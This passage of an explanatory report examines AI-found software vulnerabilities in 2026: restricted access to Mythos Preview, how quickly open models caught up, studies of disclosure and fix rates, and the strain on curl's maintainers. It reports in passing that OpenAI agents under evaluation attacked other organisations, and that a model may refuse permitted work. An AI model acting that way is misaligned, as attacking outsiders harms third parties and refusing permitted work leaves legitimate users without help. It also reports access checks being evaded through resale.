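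Defenders used their early access. Mosk found that the firms that had it more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms.

But others soon caught up. Lbath and colleagues measured how long each ability took to spread after any AI system first showed it without human help. Systems that anyone can sign up for reached "capable" results at finding and validating vulnerabilities within 7 months and "expert" results after about 9. Open-weight models took about 10 and 14 months, respectively. These figures are upper limits, because they count the time until the first documented use on real software, and a model may have had the ability earlier.

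GLM-5.3 was much faster, coming out about four months after Glasswing began. In Anthropic's test on flaws in browser engines, it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

Other evaluations also show short gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first comparable model that anyone could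 download arrived in less than three months.

The launch partners therefore had a head start of a little over four months, and the members who joined in June had less than three. A company that can find, fix and update its own software can do a lot in four months, but that is a short time for fixing flaws in other people's code. If a partner had reported such a flaw on the day Glasswing began, the usual 90-day deadline would have expired in early July. Users would then have had less than two months to install the fix before GLM-5.3 appeared, and companies can take more than six months to update most of their computers. Independent researchers could not apply for Mythos models until October, more than a month after attackers could first download GLM-5.3.

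It is also unclear how well the access checks keep attackers out. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how the checks affect misuse, and they advise defenders to assume that attackers already have these abilities. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that access was being resold illegally. This shows that some attackers get around the checks, but not how many the checks stop.

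A delay of a few months can still help, because later attackers cannot exploit flaws fixed in that time. But it helps most where somebody is ready to fix them, and it cannot replace defences that work when attackers have the same tools.

### Objections to restricted access

**Private companies decide who gets protection.** Anthropic chose Glasswing's members and kept most of their names secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose well. All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. OpenAI admits more organisations, but it also decides on each application, and a contract doesn't guarantee access.

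Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose while general release is unsafe, and that software used by hundreds of millions of people is a reasonable place to start. Fixes to that software also protect customers who never had access to the model. Anthropic has worked with the US government on the programme and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Government involvement makes the company's choices less private, but it gives other countries little say. An independent body could address the objection better, particularly if it published its criteria.

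**Early access missed much of the software and many of the organisations that matter.** Anthropic acknowledged that its first group underrepresented power, water and healthcare. Critical open-source code is also spread across many projects, and most of their maintainers have no security team. Zemlin writes that, in the past, only organisations with large budgets could afford the most advanced security tools. He supported Glasswing because it would give maintainers such tools for free.

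Maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic programme from the start, and members could scan open-source code they relied on, so the benefits extended well beyond the membership list. But a small project benefited only if its maintainer applied or someone else chose to scan it. OpenAI's subsidies help pay for access, but a water utility with no programmers may also need someone to interpret the results and install the fixes.

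**Safeguards hinder legitimate researchers.** Defenders often have to do the same work as attackers. For example, a researcher may need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, as Luna Tong did for curl. But both companies reserve their most permissive tiers for organisations, and Anthropic warns that the model may refuse permitted work even for approved users. To get Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks and provide evidence of its security work, and reviews are taking longer than the two-week target.

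Anthropic replies that ordinary users can still review code and fix known flaws, and that Defense Access covers checking vulnerabilities. An individual must provide identity papers and describe their work, and the company aims to answer within two days. That seems a modest burden for most defensive work. The objection is stronger for individual researchers who develop exploits, because they have no regular way to apply for the tier that covers that work. Attackers can use GLM-5.3 without applying to anyone, and as open models become more capable, these restrictions hinder attackers less compared with researchers who follow the rules.

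**The developers create the risk that they offer to reduce.** They also earn money from reducing it, since members pay for Mythos Preview once their credits run out, and subsidised users may become paying customers. Holding a model back from release doesn't prevent accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that attacked other organisations in July were still being evaluated.

The usual defence of building such models is that others would have built them anyway. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's attack simulations, and that the institute concluded the progress was not limited to one family of models. If Anthropic had not built Mythos Preview, similar abilities would probably have arrived within months. But every developer can use this defence, so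 it does not justify their advancing together at this speed. It does support sharing the defensive benefits early once a company has decided to build such a model.

### The developers' own bottleneck

Developers can run more copies of a model to find more flaws, but they cannot add qualified people as quickly. Before Anthropic reports a flaw in open-source code, its staff or an outside security firm normally reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and write a detailed report for the maintainers. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source code as high or critical severity, but even with outside firms helping, people had carefully assessed fewer than a third of them. Anthropic still had more than 800 confirmed flaws of that severity to report.

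Hiring more people to check findings would not be enough, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had more time to write patches. Others asked to see findings before anyone had checked them, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports by late May. These reports reach the projects sooner but leave the checking to the maintainers.

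## Can software companies keep their own products safe?

Large software companies can now find and fix more flaws in their own code than ever before, but it is less clear how much safer this makes their customers. In 2026, the companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview published far more vulnerabilities, but the number attackers exploited stayed about the same. Many customers also install fixes late or not at all.

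### Why the owner of the code has an advantage

A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to explain it to strangers and wait for them to act, as an outsider does. It has the source, its engineers know how the program is supposed to work, and they can write, test and release the fix themselves. Anthropic said this was a large part of why customers of its Claude Security tool, using a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in spring 2026.

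Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of such work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports that it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with older methods such as fuzzing and the rest with AI models.

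In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The newer system also runs the code. Mozilla built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. Through the harness, Mozilla tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug, and instructs it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The system can then discard suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Many copies run in parallel, each searching one file.

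Mozilla also had to remove duplicates, judge severity, assign the bugs and ship the fixes. It worked with the engineers receiving the reports to adapt these steps to Firefox. More than 100 people contributed code, and the work meant long days for several months. Owning the code did not remove this work, but Mozilla could call on people who already knew the code.

Owners can also skip some of the proof that outsiders have to provide. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally bases a "high" rating on the type of crash, without building an exploit. Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could use any such bug, and it would rather spend the time fixing more of them. The drawback is that nobody knows how many of the 180 would have been useful to an attacker. Most could not compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser handles web pages in a sandbox,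 an isolated process with few privileges.

Google has automated more of the process for its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that filters out spam and duplicates, reproduces each bug, rates it and sends it to the right developer. AI agents then write several candidate fixes, criticise them and add tests before a person reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

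The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its own products and found 75 flaws, which it published in 26 CVE records, according to its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). It usually publishes about five records a month, Cybersecurity Dive reported. However, flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto defenders guide refutes Mythos claim* argues that commercial code-analysis tools have found flaws like these for over twenty years. If so, the scan is weak evidence that the new AI models are special. But customers were using the flawed products, and the company had patches for the flaws ready when it published the records.

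### What early access did for 13 firms

Each of these companies was describing its own success, and none could show what would have happened without the new models. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tried to work this out from public vulnerability records. He studied 13 firms with early access, made up of IBM and the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

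His method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose firms with access go from 20 vulnerabilities a month to 50, while firms without it go from 10 to 12. The count grows 2.5-fold in the first group and 1.2-fold in the second, so the estimated effect of access is roughly a doubling. That estimate is right only if both groups' counts would have grown at the same rate without the programme.

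Mosk used monthly data from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, and estimated

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{access}_i \times \text{after}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $N_{it}$ is the number of vulnerabilities published in month $t$ in firm $i$'s products. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all firms in the same month. Using the logarithm compares firms by proportional growth, and adding 1 allows the data to include months with no vulnerabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of access, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation.

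Firms with access published about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend (the estimate was 0.784, and $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.2). They had averaged 29 a month each, so the increase was about 36 a month per firm. The number of high-impact vulnerabilities, those that could do more damage than the median one, rose by about 150%. The number that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled.

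Mosk measured the time between a firm reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. The median fell from 75 days to 22, but the number of records that had waited more than three months did not change, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

The average hides large differences between firms. These are Mosk's counts of vulnerabilities published per month for some of them:

| Firm | Access to Mythos Preview | Jan 2024 to Mar 2026 | Apr and May 2026 | Jun to Sep 2026 |
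|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | From launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | From launch | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| IBM | From May | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Linux Foundation | From launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Tenda | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Microsoft's counts are consistent with its announcement of a record 570 patched flaws in July, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years*. Apple's count rose only after June, and the Linux Foundation's barely changed. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, had the largest increase in the table.

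### How much of the increase came from the model?

Mosk's result passes several standard checks. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and the analysis shows no effect if the launch date is moved one year earlier. The estimate is still about a doubling or more when any single firm is left out. Ordinary statistical tests can overstate how certain a result is when one group has only 13 firms, but tests designed for this situation also show a clear effect.

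The Chinese comparison group is the weakest part of the design. Most of its firms are tiny, and even the 27 best known publish only about five vulnerabilities a month on average. Five companies account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities, and three of them (Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link) mainly make routers and similar equipment. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what people may share abroad.

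If the authorities had started to withhold more flaws in April 2026, Mosk's estimate would overstate the effect of access. He looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before. When he limited the analysis to the 27 best-known firms, the estimated effect was still about 90%.

He also compared the firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to this group, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the result is less statistically certain. The estimate is probably lower partly because this comparison stops in May, before Glasswing expanded. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months.

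Some of the 26 firms may also have had access to Mythos Preview. Mosk counts Cloudflare, which runs systems that carry much of the internet's traffic, as a firm without access. But Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare had used the model to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic's launch included more than 40 unnamed organisations besides the partners, so there may be other such cases. If these firms also published more because of the model, the 40% figure is too low.

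Other evidence suggests that the 120% figure overstates the effect of Mythos Preview alone. The Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from February, his estimate of Mythos Preview's effect fell to about 63%. This may subtract too much, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Google says its improved search for vulnerabilities in Chrome began with its own model, Gemini, and Palo Alto Networks was also testing a cyber model from OpenAI. The comparison cannot separate Mythos Preview from everything else that large American technology firms adopted at the same time.

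The average firm with access to Mythos Preview went from publishing 4 internally found vulnerabilities a month to 32, which fits the idea that the model helped the firm's security team. But vulnerabilities credited to outside researchers rose by more, from 18 to 54. Many of these researchers were newcomers, while established ones moved towards other companies' code. Because outside researchers did not have the model, the internal increase is better evidence of its effect than the total increase.

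Anthropic also chose the firms, which were among the largest and best-staffed in the industry. The method accounts for lasting differences in how many vulnerabilities the firms publish, but not for differences in how well they can use a new tool. A company with no security team might benefit much less from the same access.

### Do more disclosures mean safer products?

A count of disclosures shows how many flaws a company found and published, not how many remain. It also depends on how the company records them. Mozilla put 316 internally found bugs from Firefox 150 into three CVE records, while Google publishes every security bug that reaches the main version of Chrome. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs barely appear in Mosk's data, which has none for Cloudflare in April and May, perhaps because the bugs were in systems that Cloudflare runs itself.

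Attacks are closer to what customers care about. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards the share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share can fall without any attack being prevented, because it also falls when firms publish more vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves.

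Mosk found this dilution. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and he calls the fall in the share suggestive. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here because it includes only eight vulnerabilities in their products that attackers exploited within three months. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear a median of 175 days after publication, so a count over one or three months misses most of it.

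The result is still partly reassuring, because attacks did not visibly rise even though the firms gave attackers far more published flaws to study. The new flaws were about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, according to a predictive score published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Researchers also published more exploit code, roughly in line with the number of disclosures. Attackers may have had more flaws than they could use. But exploitation is so rare that Mosk's data can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate rise or fall.

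If the firms are fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found later, zero-day attacks should eventually fall. Six months is probably too soon to see a drop. Attackers had developed most of that period's zero-days before the launch, and the 13 firms together have only about four a month, too few for even a large drop to be clear so quickly.

### How long do fixes take?

The large number of vulnerabilities being found has not clearly made companies slower to fix each one. The longest data series on fix times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, reports them to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers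 only six weeks and 28 cases.

Mosk used the same programme to compare vendors. Those with early access did not become slower than others, and his estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass other people's fixes on to their users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities.

Chrome has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws that outsiders report. Lbath and colleagues found that the median fix took 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days. These flaws may have been easier to reproduce or more urgent. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, which presumably describes an urgent fix, not a typical one.

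These figures all leave out flaws that no one has fixed yet. By Anthropic's count, its partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month or so of Glasswing. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month from the 13 firms. Some of the difference is normal delay, and some of the flaws may be in internal systems and so never get a CVE record. But there may also be a large backlog of known, unfixed flaws that no public record would show.

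Steady fix times are also less reassuring than they used to be. A vendor that takes 100 days to fix a flaw is as fast as it was in 2016, but someone else is probably more likely now to find the same flaw independently in that time.

### Why a fix may not reach the customer

A company can write a fix and still ship a vulnerable product. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looked for open-source projects that had fixed a flaw in the main version of their code but had never copied the fix into the latest release. He calls these "backport gaps". In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says that by his own count he found thousands, and he describes serious flaws in well-known projects.

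The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The note attached to the change often cited the security advisory, so the gap was easy for Nisimi to find and would be easy for an attacker too. Copying a fix into older versions is mostly manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have tools for it that nobody uses or that don't work properly. A company that builds such a component into its product may install the newest release, believe it is safe, and still have the flaw.

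Even a complete release leaves a patch gap. Chrome's fixes, like curl's, become public before they are released, and they normally take weeks to reach the version that most people use. Google therefore moves serious fixes directly into that version. In July 2026 it was releasing security updates weekly and testing two a week.

After that, the user has to restart the browser. Chrome downloads updates by itself, but people put off restarting because it interrupts their work. Google is developing a way to replace parts of the running browser one at a time. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

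Business software is slower to update, because customers often run it on their own machines and test each patch first. Oracle, which sells databases and business applications, used to release its fixes in quarterly batches, but in May 2026 it added a smaller monthly update for critical flaws. It installs fixes automatically in the services it manages for customers, according to Help Net Security's *Oracle rolls out monthly security patch updates*. Customers who manage their own systems have to install the patches themselves.

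More frequent patches shorten the wait for a fix, but they also give customers more to install, and customers were already behind. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, even though attackers were already using all of them. If a vendor publishes six times as many fixes as before and its customers' IT departments stay the same size, those departments will have to postpone more of the fixes or test them less, which is the strongest argument for software that updates itself.

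### Companies without early access or security staff

A company can get started without the most restricted model. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6, which was available to anyone, to find many previously unknown flaws. It advises others to begin with simple instructions and improve from there. The pipeline Mozilla built also worked with each new model that followed.

Better models still helped. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla was also improving its harness, so not all of the difference came from the model.

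Companies without early access had to work quickly. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks estimated that attackers would broadly have similar capabilities within three to five months, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August, about three months later.

Since then, staffing has become a bigger obstacle than access for most companies. Mozilla needed engineers to build the pipeline, judge the results and repair the code. A small company may have three programmers and no security specialist. A model can suggest a patch, but installing it is risky if nobody in the company can tell whether it is correct.

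A small software company can reduce its work by using software that automatically proposes updates to outside components, which make up much of the code in a typical product. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of such security updates, and only 3% broke the build, the process that turns code into a working program. Another study found that most projects kept outdated components. Even Google, with far more staff, is moving Chrome's more than 2,300 outside components to automatic updates.

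Organisations that only use software may be safer with a hosted service than with a copy they run themselves, because the supplier installs the fixes. They then depend on that supplier, but an organisation that rarely installs patches is already poorly protected. Some equipment no longer gets fixes. Governments advise isolating it from the rest of the network, though Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured how well this works.

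### Preventing flaws and limiting the damage

Fixing existing flaws does not stop programmers from adding new ones, so Google also scans changes to Chrome before they reach users. In May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical. The scan can also catch code that was safe when written but becomes dangerous because of a change elsewhere. Mozilla planned to start checking changes in the same way.

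Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defensive measures. A "strong" grade requires a measured improvement in security in real use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and not reported only by a company selling the defence. "Moderate" requires some measured result on real software from someone other than the seller. Everything else is "weak", which means that the evidence is thin, not that the measure fails. These grades are the most relevant to software companies:

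| Measure | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Removing or disabling exposed code | Moderate | Trimming an operating system's kernel removed 50% to 85% of the code open to attack |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
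| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, manual ones in 41 |
| Dividing a program into isolated parts | Moderate | After Chrome separated websites from each other, reports of one type of flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Machine-checked proofs written with AI | Weak | Proofs for parts of 123 libraries, in one vendor's report |

Using memory-safe languages is the safety measure with the best evidence. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of its allotted memory or use memory it has already released, and attackers exploit both mistakes. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors before the program runs. The Android figures are a share of all vulnerabilities, so they do not show how much the total fell, but a drop that large over six years is hard to dismiss.

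Rust helps most with new code, and most of Chrome is still C++. Google is rewriting the parts that have had the most bugs, such as those that read images and fonts, and adding safety checks to the rest. It expects the returns from those checks to diminish within a few years. Memory errors make up only about 36% of the vulnerabilities that Mosk recorded for the Glasswing firms. A company that eliminated them all would still have missing permission checks, weak encryption and other mistakes that programmers can make in any language.

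Removing code works against every kind of flaw, because an attacker cannot exploit a feature that has been removed. With an AI model's help, one vendor removed a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before they log in through OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. But customers may be using the features a company wants to remove.

Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of these measures against an AI attacker, but Mozilla has some limited evidence from its own tests. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its more privileged process. Mozilla locked the objects by default instead of continuing to fix these bugs one by one. Its staff later read the logs of the AI search and saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed because of the change. The logs cover one type of attack, but they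 show how a design change can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Mathematical proofs could go further than tests, which only show that a program handles certain inputs correctly. A proof can cover all inputs, and a computer can check it for mistakes. In October 2026 Anthropic published proofs, written with AI, for 123 software libraries. They show that 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass data into a library, cannot crash on any input up to a certain size.

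The proofs do not cover larger inputs or uses of the library that the entry points leave out. This matters because, as Lbath and colleagues note, programs with such proofs have mostly failed where the proven part meets the unproven part. The proofs also cover only crashes. A missing permission check doesn't crash anything, so a library could pass and still give one customer access to another's data.

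## What do AI-written reports do to open-source maintainers?

When AI tools found hundreds of bugs in Firefox, Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to fix them. Few open-source projects have that many people. In 2025, AI-written reports mainly wasted maintainers' time on flaws that did not exist. The reports became much more accurate in 2026, but this increased the workload at curl, whose lead developer has documented the change closely.

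### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) analyzed a typical invented report. The supposed flaw was in a function that curl does not contain. The evidence was a crash log from a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, but the log was fake and the crash never happens.

AI-written reports took time to dismiss because they were long and sounded confident, and because a few reports in the queue were real. In the last week of 2025, curl received nine reports and confirmed one. The longest was 736 lines, and some of the claims took a long time to disprove, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025.

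*Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in bug reporting, notes that by January 2026 the team was confirming fewer than 5% of reports as vulnerabilities. At that rate the maintainers examined at least 20 reports for each real vulnerability, compared with about eight over the first six years of the bounty. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of the month. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws. He also complained that human-written reports were getting worse, and that some people seemed keener to find fault than to help. Some other organisations also suspended reporting programmes.

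At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. It received eight reports there, one of them real, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026. The team found GitHub's system for private reports inadequate and returned to HackerOne in less than a month. New reports began arriving there at once, even though curl no longer paid for them, so the number of reports evidently depended on the channel as well as on the money. The project has not restored the bounty, and its disclosure policy rules out rewards of any kind.

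### The reports became accurate

In April 2026 Stenberg announced that "slop", or careless AI-generated material, was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to about 16%. That was higher than in 2024, before AI-written reports became common, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

The number of reports rose as well. In May they were arriving twice as fast as in 2025 and four to five times as fast as in 2024, averaging more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). On 14 May curl received 18 within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many had taken two months to arrive, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. By the autumn, every report involved AI in some way.

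Other projects saw the same improvement as curl, which better models and tools explain more easily than the end of curl's bounty does. Ending the bounty may still have driven off some of the people who sent invented reports. wolfSSL (2026), a company that makes an open-source encryption library, noticed more real vulnerabilities among its reports from the autumn of 2025, before curl dropped its bounty. Liu and colleagues found a similar trend in AI-involved bug reports across 101 projects, with the valid share of the reports that maintainers had ruled on rising by about 5 percentage points per quarter.

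Some invented reports still arrive. In August, curl banned a researcher whose AI seemed to have badly misled him, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026.

### Why a good report can take longer than a bad one

A maintainer can close an invented report on finding that the function it describes doesn't exist. A plausible report has to be triaged and, if the flaw is real, seen through to a patch and an advisory. In his October talk, Stenberg said each report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer. A confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix, but few reports include a fix.

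The higher confirmed share also adds work. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, maintainers have roughly six times as many vulnerabilities that need a patch, a CVE number and an advisory. The actual totals are close to this. Stenberg writes that by mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than the 78 it had confirmed in the first six years of its bounty.

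Many other reports describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, including about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. The bug usually still needs fixing, but first someone has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it, which depends on how people use the software. AI systems often produce a strange sequence of commands that makes curl misbehave but that no real program would send. Stenberg says AI systems are still bad at telling whether a bug is a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

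Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the curl team treats a problem as "just a bug" when its risk is too small even for the lowest severity grade. Reporters don't always accept this. In December 2025 the team fixed a mistake in how curl checks a website's certificate. The mistake mattered only if the site's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, so in practice an attacker would already have needed access to the victim's machine. The team refused to issue a CVE number, and the reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June, and agreed with the team more than six months after the fix.

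Giving every minor flaw in curl a CVE number would create work for others, because curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations and security teams around the world check and update their copies after every new CVE record. The project cannot simply reject all minor flaws either, because if it refuses a number for a real vulnerability, someone else in the CVE programme can issue one.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner gave the team a concentrated dose of this work. One of curl's maintainers had enrolled the project, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

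| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change recommended in the last finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. Overall, 41 of the scanner's 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% counted as vulnerabilities, partly because the project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

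Each finding came with a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg published his account. He was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

The person who runs a scan bears little of the cost of checking its findings. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

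### A month off, and then public reports

In May, Stenberg spent almost all his working days on security reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He describes the backlog as a mental burden in itself, because any report in it might be serious.

The maintainers closed the reporting form for all of July, except to customers with support contracts. Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. They rested, reviewed other people's proposed changes and worked on neglected parts of the code. They expected a rush of saved-up reports when the form reopened on 3 August, but Stenberg (2026) counted only seven in the first week, and the team confirmed one of them.

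The relief was short, and by early September the team again had a long queue, mostly from Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026.

It is hard to know whether the break harmed anyone. Stenberg thought harm was unlikely, but a researcher who found a serious flaw in early July would have had to wait a month for the team to look at it. An attacker who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime.

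The decision in October to handle minor vulnerabilities in public was also a response to overload. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below High, so the new rule covers nearly all of them. Stenberg does not expect each report to take less work, but he hopes outsiders will do some of it. Researchers already run AI tools over curl's fixes after each release to look for similar mistakes nearby, and he would rather they did this before the release. The drawback is that attackers get more time to exploit minor flaws.

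curl is better placed than many projects to cope. Stenberg worked on it as a hobby for his first 23 years, but wolfSSL now employs him to do it full-time, and some users pay for support. Too many projects, he writes, depend on a single maintainer. His talk names 27 other projects among those struggling with security reports, including the Linux kernel, Python, Django and Wireshark.

### What happens to AI-found bugs in other projects

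Liu and colleagues studied how AI is changing ordinary bug reports. They collected 120,918 public reports opened from January 2024 to September 2026 in the Linux kernel and 100 randomly chosen popular GitHub projects. An AI model labelled each report for AI involvement, completeness and the maintainers' response. A second model labelled every report again, and three people settled the disagreements.

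One study found 3,000 reports that involved AI. Their share of all reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. These figures are probably too low, because reporters don't always disclose that they used AI.

Most of the 3,000 concerned a bug that a person had run into while using the software and then investigated or written up with AI. In 396 cases the AI had found the bug itself, usually by reading the code. Maintainers treated the two kinds differently:

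| Report | Number | Rated highly complete | Maintainer actions in first 30 days | Difference from comparable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 396 | 56% | 0.93 | 0.93 fewer |
| Person found the bug, AI helped | 2,508 | 50% | 2.18 | 0.46 more |
| No known AI involvement | 117,918 | 34% | 2.00 | |

An action here is a step such as asking for information, testing the bug or suggesting a fix. The last column compares reports from the same project and quarter, because some projects are much more responsive than others.

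Fewer than a fifth of the reports of AI-found bugs received a reply. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 never got a clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw when no user has been affected and nobody is available to answer questions.

The study covers public bug reports, so it doesn't contradict the experience of curl, where AI findings took over the maintainers' lives. Stenberg has seen a surge in vulnerability reports, but not in public bug reports. A maintainer can leave an ordinary bug report unanswered for months. Ignoring a vulnerability report is riskier, because an attacker may find the same flaw. AI-found bugs may therefore overwhelm a project's security team, while those in its ordinary bug tracker go almost unnoticed and real bugs stay unfixed.

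In the same study, when reporters used AI to reproduce and test a problem, the odds that maintainers confirmed the bug were 2.25 times as high, after allowing for differences between projects, periods and types of report. The odds were 42% higher when reporters used AI to diagnose the cause. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference, so polished writing is little evidence that a bug is real.

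Yet maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that were explicitly AI-generated (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of others. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 40%, though even the low end is more than twice the rate for other reproducers. Both results make sense if AI is good at building reproducers but some reporters don't run them before submitting them.

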